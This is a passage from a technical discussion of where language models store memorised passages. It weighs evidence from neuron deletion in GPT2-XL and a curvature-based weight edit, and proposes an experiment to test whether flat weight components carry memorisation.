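To test the role of layers, Chang and colleagues deleted about 300 neurons from GPT2-XL, either spread over 47 layers or all from one layer. Spreading the deletions damaged the target passage more than deleting from any single layer, except for one of the lowest layers, where deletion also badly damaged the other memorised passages.

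These findings are compatible if recitation is a process that runs through the whole network. In the account that Dentan and colleagues take from Huang, Yang and Potts, certain tokens in the prefix act as triggers. The triggers' representations in the low layers encode a few important tokens of the suffix, and the model works out the rest from the surrounding tokens using its general language ability. Deleting weights at either end of this process could stop the recitation, but on this account much of the passage is not stored anywhere as text.

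The curvature edit targets late layers because Merullo and colleagues found, by tuning on known passages, that deletion worked best there. This doesn't show that most of the text is stored in those layers.

### What the curvature edit locates

Merullo and colleagues claim that memorised items, as a group, depend more on the flat components of a weight matrix than ordinary inputs do. They do not claim to have located any single passage, and ranking the components by curvature does not link any of them to a particular passage. Finding the components that one passage uses would require measuring something about that passage, such as its gradients.

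*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) uses a similarly modest definition, in which localising a memory means finding an internal signal associated with it, without claiming that the memory is in "one unique physical component".

Some objections that rule out storage of a passage at a single location don't rule out a link between a group of weight components and memorisation. The curvature edit is supposed to suppress many passages at once, so suppressing them together doesn't count against it. The success of an SVD edit in another layer isn't much of an objection either, because flat components can be important for memorisation without being the only weights that are.

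It is still unclear, even for the image classifier, whether the flat components contain the memorised content or only help the network reach it. To label a photograph of a dog "teapot", the network has to recognise that photograph and connect it with the wrong class. The edit changed the first and last layers. In the first layer, it may have removed the fine details the network used to recognise the photograph, while later layers kept the connection to "teapot". The network would then give the true label, as it usually did after the edit. Editing each of the two layers separately would help distinguish these possibilities.

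Further training may also change where content is stored. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B mattered for various tasks during fine-tuning. The important components changed substantially, even for a task the model could already do well. They changed more in attention than in the MLP layers, which is somewhat reassuring for the curvature edit because it changes only MLP matrices. But the study covered tasks, not recited passages, so it is unclear whether the flat components identified before fine-tuning would still be the right ones to delete afterwards.

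One could test the group claim more directly by briefly training two copies of a model on the same ordinary text in the same order, but adding a set of new passages, repeated until memorised, to the training of one copy. The difference between the two sets of final weights would come mostly from the new passages, and one could calculate how much of it lies in the components that the curvature edit deletes. The random weight sets that Boglioni and colleagues used would be less suitable, because confining a change to scattered weights tends to spread it over many components, whatever the text.

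This test would need a baseline, because flat components probably far outnumber the rest, so almost any change to the weights would lie mostly in them. If the group claim is right, the share of the change that lies in flat components should be larger when the model memorises passages than when it learns from an equal amount of new text without memorising it.
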